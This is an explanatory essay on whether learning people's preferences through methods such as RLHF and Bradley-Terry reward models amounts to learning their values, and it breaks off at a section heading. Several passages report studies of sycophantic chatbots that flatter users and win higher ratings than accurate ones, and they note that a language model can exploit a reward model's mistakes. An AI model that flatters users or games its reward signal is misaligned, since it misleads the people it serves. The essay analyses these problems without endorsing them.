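# Does learning human preferences amount to learning human values?

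## Preferences, values and how machines learn from choices

Preference learning is a family of machine-learning methods that fit a model to people's choices, ratings or comparisons to predict which of two options a person would prefer. Companies use it to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that people find helpful, and they often describe the result as aligned with human values. That description equates what people choose with what they hold to be good or right. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend or in keeping with their values, disagree about whether learning people's preferences amounts to learning their values.

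Suppose a woman gives a chatbot the first chapter of her novel and receives two replies. One praises the chapter, and the other politely points out that nothing happens in it. When the company asks which reply she prefers, she clicks on the praise. She also values honesty, and would be annoyed to find that a friend had praised the chapter only to please her. A model fitted to her click learns that she ranks the praise higher, but it may learn nothing about how much she values honesty.

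A similar split appears between what people say they want from AI and how they rate it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, read 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries about how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common value, mentioned in 49% of the answers. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of four versions of the same chatbot. In separate tests, where a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the version instructed to put accuracy above agreement ended up right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the version without special instructions and 8.7% for the most flattering version. Yet participants gave the accurate version the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction. Its satisfaction rating was 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for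 the version without special instructions.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on one set of tasks and approval on another, so nobody in the study knowingly chose a false answer over a true one, and the accurate version may have been rated lower because of its tone. The survey and the experiment also had different participants. But the results show how a developer who trained only on the ratings could move away from what people say they want when asked to describe a good assistant.

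### Kinds of preference, and values

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call it a "thin" concept because it has no content beyond "better". A habit of choosing something, a liking for it and a considered judgment in its favour can all count as the same preference. The usual division into stated, revealed and idealized preferences, which AI Safety Book's *Preferences* also teaches, sorts them by how we could find out about them.

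| Term | Meaning | Example: a man who reads the news on his phone |
|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | A preference that a person reports on request, for instance by picking the better of two answers | He tells a pollster that he prefers foreign reporting to celebrity gossip |
| Revealed preference | A preference that an observer infers from what a person actually chooses or does | He opens the gossip first on most mornings |
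| Idealized preference | What a person would prefer with full information and good reasoning | He would drop his favourite gossip site if he knew that it invents its stories |
| Task preference | A preference about how to do a particular job | He likes a three-line summary better than a full page |
| Values | What people hold to be good or right and would give as reasons for their choices | He thinks citizens ought to know what their government does abroad |

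The rows overlap. For example, when a contractor picks the better of two summaries, the choice is both a stated preference and a task preference. Most comparisons used to train chatbots are like this, which is one reason critics doubt that they capture values.

A record of which AI assistant people prefer leaves out their reasons for preferring it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment in which 500 people talked briefly with a flattering, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. Most (54.6%) picked the flattering one. They were especially likely to report that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but no more likely than the others to report that it gave the most useful advice. People who picked the challenging assistant more often cited objective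 advice.

Idealized preferences seem closer to what people care about because they filter out ignorance and haste. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) lists the usual conditions for idealizing preferences (rational reflection, full information, no pressure and enough time), but points out that these conditions are themselves preferences about preferences. The wishes of a calm, informed self count for more only if somebody prefers that self to the hurried one. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, adds an older worry from David Hume that a person can be fully informed, reason without error and still want to hurt someone.

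Unlike all of these, values work as reasons. Many of them are also thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. Calling a remark "cruel" reports that it was meant to wound and also condemns it, whereas calling it "worse" only condemns it. The word "value" has a separate meaning in reinforcement learning, where, as Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences*, it is a numerical estimate of future reward. Papers on chatbot training cause confusion by using both senses without always distinguishing them.

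"Alignment" is also ambiguous. If a landlord asks a chatbot for a letter that will frighten an elderly tenant into leaving, and the chatbot writes an effective one, it has done what the landlord intends but gone against the tenant's values, most other people's, and possibly the landlord's own. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. A system can do well on one and badly on another, so a claim that a method "aligns" a model is incomplete unless it specifies which one.

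### Two senses of "learning values"

A system has learned human values in one sense if it represents them accurately, so that it can predict what people would approve of or tell which of two remarks is cruel. It has learned them in another sense if they guide what it does. People often have one kind of learning without the other. A con man, for example, may understand his victim's loyalty to her family better than the family does and use that understanding to rob her.

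The distinction is pressing for language models because they may learn values in the first sense fairly easily. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a model which imitates enough human text may approximate the meaning of many evaluative words. If so, a model could have a usable understanding of honesty before anyone collects preference comparisons, and preference training would still have to get the model to act on that understanding.

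### From comparisons to a score

The best-known way to train on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It receives a number, called the reward, for each attempt and shifts toward whatever brings higher rewards. In a video game, the reward can be the points. Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good summary or a kind reply, so RLHF bases the reward on human comparisons instead.

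*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that human judgments could take the place of a hand-written reward function at a reasonable cost. Contractors watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots, and picked the better clip in three to five seconds. One neural network learned to predict their picks, and another learned to behave in ways that the first would score highly. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback, though few people could specify that movement in terms of joint angles, and most can recognise it.

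Five years later Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, across a wide range of written requests. Before the preference learning began, they had about 40 contractors write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

1. Collect comparisons. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36.
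2. Fit a score. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give every answer a number, so that the answer the contractors preferred in each pair tended to get the higher one.
3. Train the model to raise the score. The language model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning adjusted the language model toward higher scores. A penalty for drifting too far from the imitation-trained version held it back from odd answers that score well without being good.

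In the third step, the reward model judges the language model's answers in place of the contractors, so the language model can exploit any mistake the reward model makes about their preferences. The method worked well by its own measure, since contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size.

The link between comparisons and scores is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

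P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

Suppose answer A has a score of 2 and answer B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that people will pick A with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%, and if A's score is 3 points higher, it is about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate the odds of a win.

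Fitting uses the formula to infer scores from choices. The computer starts with arbitrary scores, calculates how probable they make the choices people made, and adjusts the scores to make those choices more probable. If 73 of 100 contractors picked A, the best-fitting gap is very close to 1. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes press the wrong button even when the right one is obvious.

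Adding 5 to both scores makes them 7 and 6, but the difference is still 1 and the prediction is still 0.73. Every pair of scores with the same gap fits the comparisons equally well, so the data determine only the differences between scores, not how good the answers are. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones can produce identical records. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the contractors' own written answers. One could also add 5 to the score of every answer about cake recipes and 500 to the score of every answer about chest pain without changing any prediction. This is because people compare answers to the same prompt, so the scores contain no information about which subject matters more.

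The gap between two scores also doesn't show what kind of disagreement produced it. A gap of 1 could come from a hundred people who each mildly prefer A but waver, or from 73 who firmly prefer A and 27 who firmly prefer B, perhaps on principle. Disagreement is common in practice, and Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) compares the fitted score to a hidden social welfare function, meaning a rule nobody openly chose for trading one person's wishes against another's.

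None of this makes the formula a mistake. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, states that the Bradley-Terry model does not assume human values really are single numbers, and recommends treating the model as a local approximation to a complicated process. Ouyang and colleagues likewise wrote that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to any broader notion of human values.

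RLHF also puts the two senses of learning values into different networks. The reward model only represents preferences, accurately or not. The language model acts, and is trained to score highly, but nothing in the procedure requires it to care about, or even represent, whatever led the contractors to choose as they did. A result from Ouyang and colleagues hints at a possible consequence. InstructGPT wrote less toxic text than GPT-3 when instructed to be respectful, but much more when instructed to be toxic. The contractors had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, so the model was doing what the feedback rewarded. But it used whatever grasp of offensiveness it had both to avoid toxic text and to produce it.

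### How the fields came together

RLHF combines ideas from fields that long had little to do with one another. Economists and philosophers contributed the idea that a number can represent how much someone wants something. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert traces this idea from the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised readers to weigh goods and evils by their probability, through Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure all of life on one scale, to Frank Ramsey, who in 1931 worked out how to measure belief and preference together. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences obey a few axioms (for instance, that someone who ranks A over B and B over C also ranks A over C), one utility function can represent them.

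Real people do not always choose the same way twice, so psychologists and statisticians added chance to the model. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) lists Louis Thurstone, Duncan Luce and the economist Daniel McFadden among those who took this approach. Their models differ mainly in the distribution of the random noise. Bradley and Terry's formula is a model of this kind, and an economist would recognise fitting a reward model as ordinary estimation of a choice model.

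The term "reward" came from experiments on how animals learn, and the mathematics for maximising it over time came from control engineering in the 1950s. Reinforcement learning grew out of both. By about 2011, researchers were already training small systems on human ratings and rankings. Christiano and colleagues later made the idea work with deep neural networks. Researchers began applying the method to language models in 2019, and ChatGPT made it famous.

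Lambert thinks the merger went wrong because RLHF treats engineering costs, game rewards and human preferences as the same kind of thing. Engineering costs are measurable and game rewards are fixed, but human preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, and have many dimensions. RLHF therefore uses reinforcement learning's tools without their mathematical guarantees, which assume a stable reward. This is a fair criticism of the theory, but it does not show that the method fails in practice. The contractors' judgments of InstructGPT suggest that it works for many everyday tasks.

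### What companies do now

Language models now learn from other sources besides human comparisons. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) divides the later training of a language model into imitation of good answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning on problems where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics. In this account, preference training largely teaches style and tastes that are hard to put into numbers, although developers also used it early on to make models less harmful.

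The comparisons often no longer come from people. Another language model may act as judge, sometimes with a rubric for the particular prompt. In Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, the judging model works from a short list of written principles. Developers also build pairs automatically. For example, they can ask a model for a description of the ocean in lowercase letters, ask again without that condition, and label the lowercase answer "preferred", although nobody has expressed a preference. The Bradley-Terry model, which *From Weights to Words* (2026) still treats as the standard starting point, can be fitted to these labels as easily as to a person's. "Trained on preferences" is therefore a looser description than it was in 2022, and some of what a current model has learned about good conduct comes from written rules rather than people's choices.

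### Four views and three questions

On one view, machine learning has always worked on alignment, since even an image classifier can count as a model of which label people prefer. Preferentists hold that preferences can represent human values well enough, and that AI should satisfy those preferences. Others want developers to teach values directly, in words and principles, instead of hoping that a model will learn them from comparisons. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, among others, take values to be the reasons from which people construct their preferences. On their view, a model that learns only how people rank options is missing those reasons.

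These camps disagree on three questions. Is it possible to infer a person's values from enough of their choices? In practice, do people's choices conflict with their values often and badly enough to matter? And does a model that has learned what people value act accordingly?

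## The view that machine learning has always worked on alignment

Search engines, advertising systems and translation programs learned from people's choices long before anyone used RLHF on a chatbot. A search engine can treat a click on the third result as a sign that the user preferred it to the two above. An advertiser can show two versions of a banner and keep the one that more people click. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) notes that recommender, advertising, search and translation systems all use human feedback and revealed preferences. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) also includes systems that configure software automatically. If learning from people's choices is alignment, engineers have been doing it for decades under other names.

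The strongest version of the view covers systems that use no ratings or clicks. People build a spam filter to keep certain messages out of their inbox, and they call it accurate when it removes the messages they would have removed. On this view, an engineer who reduces the filter's errors is making a machine do what people want. The view also holds that an image classifier has learned which label people prefer for each picture, and that RLHF is only the latest step in work the field has done from the start.

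That strong form of the view is a reconstruction. Some writers defend the historical continuity, and others defend the mathematical link between classification and preference learning, but no prominent author appears to have combined the two and concluded that all of machine learning is work on alignment. These two claims have much better support than the conclusion, so it makes sense to assess them separately.

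### An older field with the same aim

The nearest thing to a published defence of this view is *HCC Is All You Need* (Gilbert, 2024), which comes from outside machine learning. Gilbert argues that alignment is a type of human-centered computing, the academic study of how to fit technology to the people who use it. He sets aside worries about superintelligence and considers only "the sensible kind" of alignment, building AI systems that respect human intentions and values. Researchers in human-centered computing have struggled with that problem for more than 40 years. They ask who the users are, what those users want and how to find out, how stable those wants are, and whether the technology is good for the people who have it. Gilbert suggests that we may not need the word "alignment".

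The argument takes less than a page and is partly a joke. "In an effort to observe norms", Gilbert restates it as an equation in which an AI system minimises its total loss (a number for how badly it is doing) over "the space of what people want". All the difficulty lies in specifying that space, which is presumably Gilbert's point.

Gilbert credits human-centered computing, though, not machine learning. The designer of a classifier can ignore several of the questions on Gilbert's list. A classifier can match its labels perfectly even if nobody has asked whether it is good for the people it classifies. So the paper is evidence that alignment is an old goal, but hardly evidence that people who trained models were already pursuing it.

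The computer scientist Jessica Hullman took up the same claim in a 2024 post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog. Hullman agrees that the two fields share a goal but doubts that alignment researchers want what the older field offers. They want help with narrow questions, such as how to design the task in which annotators pick the better answer, and Hullman suspects that psychophysics (the measurement of perception) or decision science would help more with those. A specialist in human-computer interaction can add a willingness to rethink the objective from the start. Hullman compares this to a consulting statistician telling a client that no clever technique will rescue the data and that they should have collected different data.

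One reader objected that alignment research seems considerably broader than that. If a powerful system contained a component whose goal conflicted with human goals, and the system were clever enough to manipulate people, better interface design would not obviously help. Hullman answered that the field covers far more than interfaces, but was not surprised that two fields sharing such a broad goal pursue it very differently.

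That answer seems right, and it weakens the argument from continuity. Two fields can share a goal and still have separate histories, as lockmaking and criminal sentencing do, though locksmiths and judges both want fewer burglaries.

In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, recalls how hard it was to explain alignment researchers' ideas to mainstream machine-learning researchers. They expected to set a system's goal by writing a reward function, so even the idea of giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language did not fit how they thought. Neither did "situational awareness", roughly a system's knowledge of what it is and what circumstances it is in. Both ideas later proved useful for describing chatbots. Ngo has a side in this dispute, and one participant's memories are weak evidence about a whole field, but these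 ideas should have been easier to explain if machine learning had been working on alignment all along.

### Classification as choice

The mathematical part of the argument doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Take a classifier that must label a photograph "cat", "dog" or "fox". The network gives each label a score, say 2, 1 and 0. A standard last step, called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

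P(label k) = exp(score k) / (exp(score 1) + exp(score 2) + … + exp(score m))

Here m is the number of labels. The exponentials of 2, 1 and 0 are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 67%, "dog" 24% and "fox" 9%.

In 1959 Duncan Luce proposed a rule for how people choose. Each option has a positive strength, and the probability that a person picks it is its strength divided by the total strength of all the options. The softmax is Luce's rule with each label's strength set to the exponential of its score.

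Training fits that rule to data. The usual penalty, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the label the annotator chose. The penalty is about 0.41 if the annotator wrote "cat" and about 2.41 if the annotator wrote "fox". Adjusting the network to minimize the total penalty makes the annotators' labels as probable as possible. In this sense a classifier is a fitted model of which label people choose, and an economist could use the same method to model how shoppers choose among brands of coffee.

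With only two labels, A and B, the softmax is exp(score A) / (exp(score A) + exp(score B)). Dividing the top and bottom by exp(score A) gives

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

which is the Bradley-Terry formula that developers use to fit reward models.

Specialists in preference learning have long known about the connection between classification and preferences. *Interpretable preference learning* (2018) writes an ordinary classification example as a set of preferences, with the correct label preferred to each of the others. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) shows that, conversely, one can treat a person's preferences among labels as a classification problem.

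The two kinds of data still differ. Ten possible labels form 45 pairs, and labeling an image "cat" ranks only the nine pairs that include "cat". It doesn't indicate whether "dog" is a better wrong answer than "truck". *Advances in Machine Learning for the Behavioral Sciences* (2019) treats this as the key difference, since preference learning typically starts from comparisons, whereas conventional training starts from single correct answers. Much of what people care about is reflected in how they would rank the wrong answers. If the training images for a self-driving car have only correct labels, they don't show that mistaking a child for a traffic cone is worse than mistaking a child for a cyclist.

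The word "choose" causes a further problem. A radiologist who labels a scan "pneumonia" chooses that label because she believes it is true, not because she wants the patient to have pneumonia. Her preference for true labels over false ones is the same for every scan, while the lungs vary, so a network trained on ten thousand of her labels can learn a lot about lungs but nothing about her preference. The same formula and penalty would also train a network to predict rain from air pressure, even though nobody chooses whether it rains.

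### The cost of a mistake

Preferences do matter once somebody has to act on the classifier's output. Suppose a missed case of pneumonia, which may kill the patient, is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, which means some worry and another test. If the probability of pneumonia is p, sending the patient home has an expected harm of 99p, and flagging the patient has an expected harm of 1 − p. Flagging is better when 99p is greater than 1 − p, which is true when p is above 0.01.

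Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 2% chance of pneumonia, so about 20 of them have it. If the penalty is 99 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm, sending everyone home gives a total of 20 × 99 = 1,980, while flagging everyone produces 980 false alarms and a total of 980. It makes sense to flag them all, although each one is almost certainly healthy. If the chance were 0.5%, it would be better to send them all home, for a penalty of 495 rather than 995.

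A program that always reports the more probable of two diagnoses has a threshold of 50%, which treats the two possible mistakes as equally bad. Its designers may never have discussed this trade-off, but the program makes it in every diagnosis. This is the best evidence for the view that ordinary machine learning involves human preferences.

Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, tested what happens when engineers try to teach such a preference to the network itself. Engineers commonly put the 99 into the training penalty, so that an error on a pneumonia scan counts 99 times as much as an error on another scan. They assume that a network trained on the human's objective will serve that objective best, which Autor and colleagues call the "aligned learning premise". The alternative is to train without any weights, let the network estimate plain probabilities, and apply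 the 99 afterwards. With two classes, the adjustment is

adjusted probability = 99p / (99p + (1 − p))

An estimate of 1% becomes 50%, and an estimate of 2% becomes 67%. Reporting the more probable diagnosis after this adjustment means flagging every patient whose original estimate was above 1%.

Autor and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays and gave the extra weight in turn to pneumonia, an enlarged heart, a collapsed lung, and "infiltration", a general term for something in the lung that shouldn't be there. Pneumonia was the rarest, at 0.3% of the training data. They also used CIFAR, a standard benchmark of small photographs, and gave the extra weight to the hardest category, which was cats in the ten-category version and maple trees in the hundred-category version. They trained each network five times and scored both methods by the human's objective, including the weights. The table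 gives the averages. Lower losses and higher decision scores are better. The decision score measures only the final verdicts.

| Class with extra weight | Loss: weights in training | Loss: weights afterwards | Decision score: weights in training | Decision score: weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
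| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Cats | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Maple trees | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Ignoring the human's objective during training and adjusting for it afterwards gave a lower loss in every row than including it in training. For every class except infiltration, the worst of the five runs with weights applied afterwards beat the best of the five with weights in training. The decisions themselves improved less, by about 6% for pneumonia and not at all for two other conditions, because a better probability estimate often leads to the same decision.

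The human's preference still had to be included at some stage, either during training or afterward. Autor and colleagues also scored networks that they had trained without weights and never adjusted, and these did significantly worse by the human's objective than the networks trained with weights.

Their explanation is that a classifier must both learn what a scan shows and choose what to report given what it has learned. The weight of 99 gives the right incentive for choosing but a poor one for learning. Suppose one group of scans has a 20% chance of pneumonia and another has a 60% chance. Without weights, the best reports are 20% and 60%, so training strongly rewards a network for learning to tell the groups apart. With weights, the best reports are 96% and 99%, which are so close that training gives little reward for learning the difference. If only pneumonia cases counted, the best report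 would be "pneumonia" for every scan. Under this theory, the weights might still help on tasks where the early learning is easy, because they increase the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities.

### Learning facts and learning preferences

In the more successful procedure, the network learned how probable each condition was given the scan, and a person set the ratio of 99 after training. If a hospital decided that a missed case was only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, it could change the ratio and flag patients whose probability was above roughly 2%, without retraining the network. It would be odd to say that this network had learned what people prefer. For diagnosis at least, the result counts against recasting classification as preference learning.

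A defender could reply that we should judge the network and the adjustment together, and that the whole system does serve the doctors. Autor and colleagues define alignment in much this way, by whether the system as a whole gives the human the best expected result. But this reply changes the claim. Nobody disputes that designers have built people's preferences into machines by hand. The recasting was supposed to show that the machines had been learning those preferences from data.

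A careful reader might not rest too much on the experiment, however, since the threshold calculation had already separated the probability from the costs. That separation would hold even if training with weights had performed better. The experiment adds evidence that keeping the two apart can also be better engineering, but this evidence comes from two applications and mostly from one very lopsided ratio, which the economists set themselves and did not obtain from doctors. Engineers also use such weights for an unrelated reason, to stop a network from neglecting a class that is rare in the data. Somebody who found a 99 in the code could not tell whether it expressed a view about missed diagnoses or made up for a shortage of examples. For the X-rays, Autor and colleagues also tried weights based purely on rarity, with larger weights for rarer classes. Applying them after training again gave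 a lower loss than training with them, 0.696 against 0.723.

The separation is also much harder to make for chatbots. Whether a patient has pneumonia doesn't depend on who is looking at the scan. But there may be no independent fact about which of two summaries is better for the network to learn first and weigh later, because people's preference is what it is supposed to learn. A reward model does learn preferences, and it has the form of a two-label classifier. So whether a classifier has learned about people's preferences or about lungs depends on what its labels record.

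### What a restatement can prove

Any task with right and wrong outputs can be restated as preferring the right ones. A network that learns to add, for example, can be described as preferring 4 to 5 as the answer to 2 + 2. If that were enough for alignment, a pocket calculator would be aligned with human values, and the claim that machine learning has always worked on alignment would be true but trivial.

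In the technical literature, "prefer" often involves no person. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) introduces the field as a way of profiling what users like, but its formal definition has one label preferred over another "by instance x". Under that definition, a scan can "prefer" the label "pneumonia" to another label. *Predicting Rankings of Software Verification Competitions* (2017) uses the same notation to rank tools that check software for errors, which doesn't imply that software has values. The notation is convenient and causes no problems in its own field. But even if classification is preference learning in this formal sense, it doesn't follow that it has been learning what people want.

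Preference learning can also be rewritten as classification. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a separate yes-or-no classifier for each pair of labels, or 45 classifiers for ten labels, and combines their results into a ranking. If rewriting classification as preference learning showed that classifiers were always doing alignment, the reverse would show equally well that RLHF was only ever labelling. These conclusions can't both be right, and the mathematics gives no reason to prefer either.

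Autor and colleagues mention a similar worry about their own analysis. Any object, even a stone, can be said to have the objective of being and behaving exactly as it does. They suggest that classification with unequal error costs is perhaps the simplest extension of ordinary classification for which their way of talking about a machine's objective isn't a tautology. That threshold seems reasonable because the system should have behaved differently if the costs had been different, so a claim about which costs it serves can be false.

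Language models are a harder test of this view than X-rays are. Predicting the next word is a classification task with tens of thousands of possible labels, and the correct labels are words that human writers chose. If classifiers learn what people prefer, GPT-3 was a model of human preferences before it was trained on any comparisons between answers. But Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the answers of a far smaller model, further trained on the contractors' demonstrations and rankings, to GPT-3's.

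A defender of this view could answer that GPT-3 had learned the preferences of the people who wrote its training text, and that the people using it wanted something else. I think this is the best answer available, but it weakens the view. It implies that a system can fit millions of human choices and still fail to do what its user asks, so fitting human choices is not sufficient for the kind of alignment the user cares about.

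### The decisions that carry values

The view is still partly right, because somebody has to decide what a system will count as a correct answer, and that decision often depends on values. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the example of predictive policing, where developers train models on historical arrest records. Arrests are a poor measure of crime, partly because they depend on where the police patrol. A model could predict arrests perfectly and still reproduce the bias in the records, and LaCroix points out that the communities most affected have the least opportunity to correct it.

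The choice of labels also matters. If a moderation system sorts comments into "toxic" and "acceptable", someone has to decide whether a bitter joke about one's own religion is toxic, and the two labels can't record that the joke was cruel but fair. Setting the threshold means deciding how many harmless comments the company will delete to catch one more harmful one. These are questions about what is good or bad for people, and engineers were answering them before "alignment" was a term in machine learning.

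Practitioners often answered these questions by default, using whatever labels were easy to get and a threshold of 50%. So machine learning has long faced the problem, but it is less clear that the field deserves much credit for working on it.

### Which definition of alignment?

Whether ordinary machine learning counts as work on alignment depends a great deal on the definition of alignment. According to the common understanding described in *Constructive Alignment* (2026), alignment succeeds when a system reliably produces outcomes that people judge desirable or acceptable. A good spam filter easily meets this definition.

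The paper itself describes the definition as inadequate if it reduces to satisfying the preferences people express. People form some of their preferences while using a system, so such a definition cannot distinguish a system that respects what they want from one that meets its objective by shaping what they want. This is a problem for the historical argument, which relies on recommenders and advertising. Under this definition, a video site would look better aligned as its users gradually came to crave whatever it served.

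LaCroix also defines the alignment problem broadly, but reaches a different conclusion. The definition comes from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent, as a shareholder does to a manager. For AI, an alignment problem can arise whenever the system's objective differs from the principal's true objective, or whenever one of them has information that the other lacks. The problem gets worse when several groups have a claim to be the principal and want different things. Ordinary machine learning has always been full of alignment problems in this sense, since a badly chosen measure of success is enough to cause one, and improving a model's accuracy may do nothing to solve them. LaCroix argues that technical design alone cannot solve them either, because institutions have to settle whose interests count and how much misalignment to accept.

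Other definitions exclude most ordinary machine learning. A 2022 post by Thomas Woodside and Hendrycks, from their series on pragmatic AI safety, treats alignment as reducing the hazards that result from models pursuing the wrong goals. Their research directions include making models honest and averse to gaining power. They set aside preferences about films or summaries as task preferences, which they consider less fundamental than values such as wellbeing and impartiality. By their standard, building a recommender that predicts which films someone will enjoy is not progress on alignment.

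In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collect several of these rival readings and doubt that arguing about them settles anything. Some people separate what an AI can do from its "aimability", or how easily it can be directed toward a chosen goal. In the pneumonia case, reading scans more accurately would be a gain in capability, while being able to replace the 99 with a 50 is closer to aimability. The opposing argument, which Ren and colleagues call "alignment as AGI", is that people prefer smarter models, so if alignment means satisfying preferences, it includes making AI more intelligent in general. They present this as a reason not to work on alignment. Supporters of the strong view reach nearly the same conclusion but welcome it.

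Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, propose that research belongs to AI safety, a wider field than alignment, if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. Work on bias, privacy and misinformation therefore qualifies, although many safety researchers treat it as marginal. In the hospital example, a project to stop the classifier from missing dangerous cases would qualify, but one to make it run faster on cheaper hardware would not. A test like this would be a sensible way to decide which ordinary machine learning work deserves credit, though aims can be hard to establish, and a project with a good aim can still fail.

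The choice of definition also has practical consequences. *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that a measure can promote alignment in one sense and hinder it in another. For example, training a model to follow instructions more faithfully would also make it more useful to the landlord who wants to frighten a tenant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a field's boundaries affect who is treated as an expert and whose concerns reach policymakers. If all machine learning were alignment, a company could describe its entire research budget as safety spending. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as progress on safety. The Gradient's *The Artificiality of Alignment* does not object to building products, but doubts that methods shaped by the need to sell them are well suited to averting a catastrophe.

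Critch and Krueger accept the historical claim but don't draw the strong conclusion from it. They count product recommendation as a real application of preference learning, but report concerns that present methods cannot infer human preferences in enough detail to direct an AI so powerful that people could not stop it. A viewer who wastes an evening on a badly recommended film can choose another the next day, but people might have no chance to correct a mistake made by such an AI.

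## The view that preferences are the right guide to values

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shares the worry about machines too powerful to correct. Russell proposes having them learn people's preferences without ever being certain of them. *Human Compatible* (2019) sets out three principles, which Russell restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Under these principles, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as it can, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its information about them ultimately comes from human behaviour.

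Readers of Russell's book kept asking whose values he meant to put into machines. In his answer, reprinted in Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell attributes the question to the ambiguity of the word "values". In ordinary speech, values help people resolve moral dilemmas, whereas in economics and AI "value" is roughly utility, a measure of how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". Russell intends the technical sense and would rather say "preferences", which has fewer moral overtones. He argues that designers should not put in values, because they are unlikely to get them exactly right and an error could be catastrophic. A machine should instead learn to predict, separately for each person, which life that person would prefer.

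These preferences cover much more than which of two replies someone likes better. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines them as preferences among "lotteries over complete futures", meaning how a person would rank entire possible futures, including uncertain ones. The novelist who clicked on the praise may still prefer a future in which she repairs her dull first chapter and finds a publisher. Evidence of these preferences includes what people ask for, what they permit and what they leave undone, so misleading clicks are no objection to Russell's view. He has long criticised social media algorithms that maximise clicks, arguing that they learn to make people's clicking more predictable instead of adjusting to what people want.

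### Choice as public evidence

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, but nobody could measure that pleasure, so later economists built a theory on preferences instead. As the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry *Preferences* (2022) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto concluded that economists should only rank options, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. This definition is attractive because economists can agree on what a shopper chose even when they disagree about what she was thinking.

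This works only if her choices are consistent. The usual test is the weak axiom of revealed preference, under which someone who picks X when Y is available must never pick Y when X is available. Bernheim, an economist who defends choice as the standard of welfare, points out that when the axiom holds, an observer can tell whether she prefers X or Y from which one she takes, without a theory of what lies behind the choice. Most economists who give policy advice go further and assume that the preferences people reveal are identical to the ones that represent their best interests, an assumption Dalton and Ghosal describe as standard.

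This view has a moral case as well as a scientific one. An economist who values a new bus route by what people will pay to ride it can leave passengers to decide whether their trips are worthwhile. Russell wants something similar for machines, whose designers could then serve people with very different ideas of a good life without first agreeing on one.

The axiom can fail for good reasons. The encyclopedia describes a guest who stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is to go home, but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine. These choices are inconsistent under the axiom, but they make sense because the guest has learned something about the friend from the second offer. To recognize this, an observer has to consider what the guest is thinking, which Samuelson had hoped to leave out.

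### From a ranking to a number

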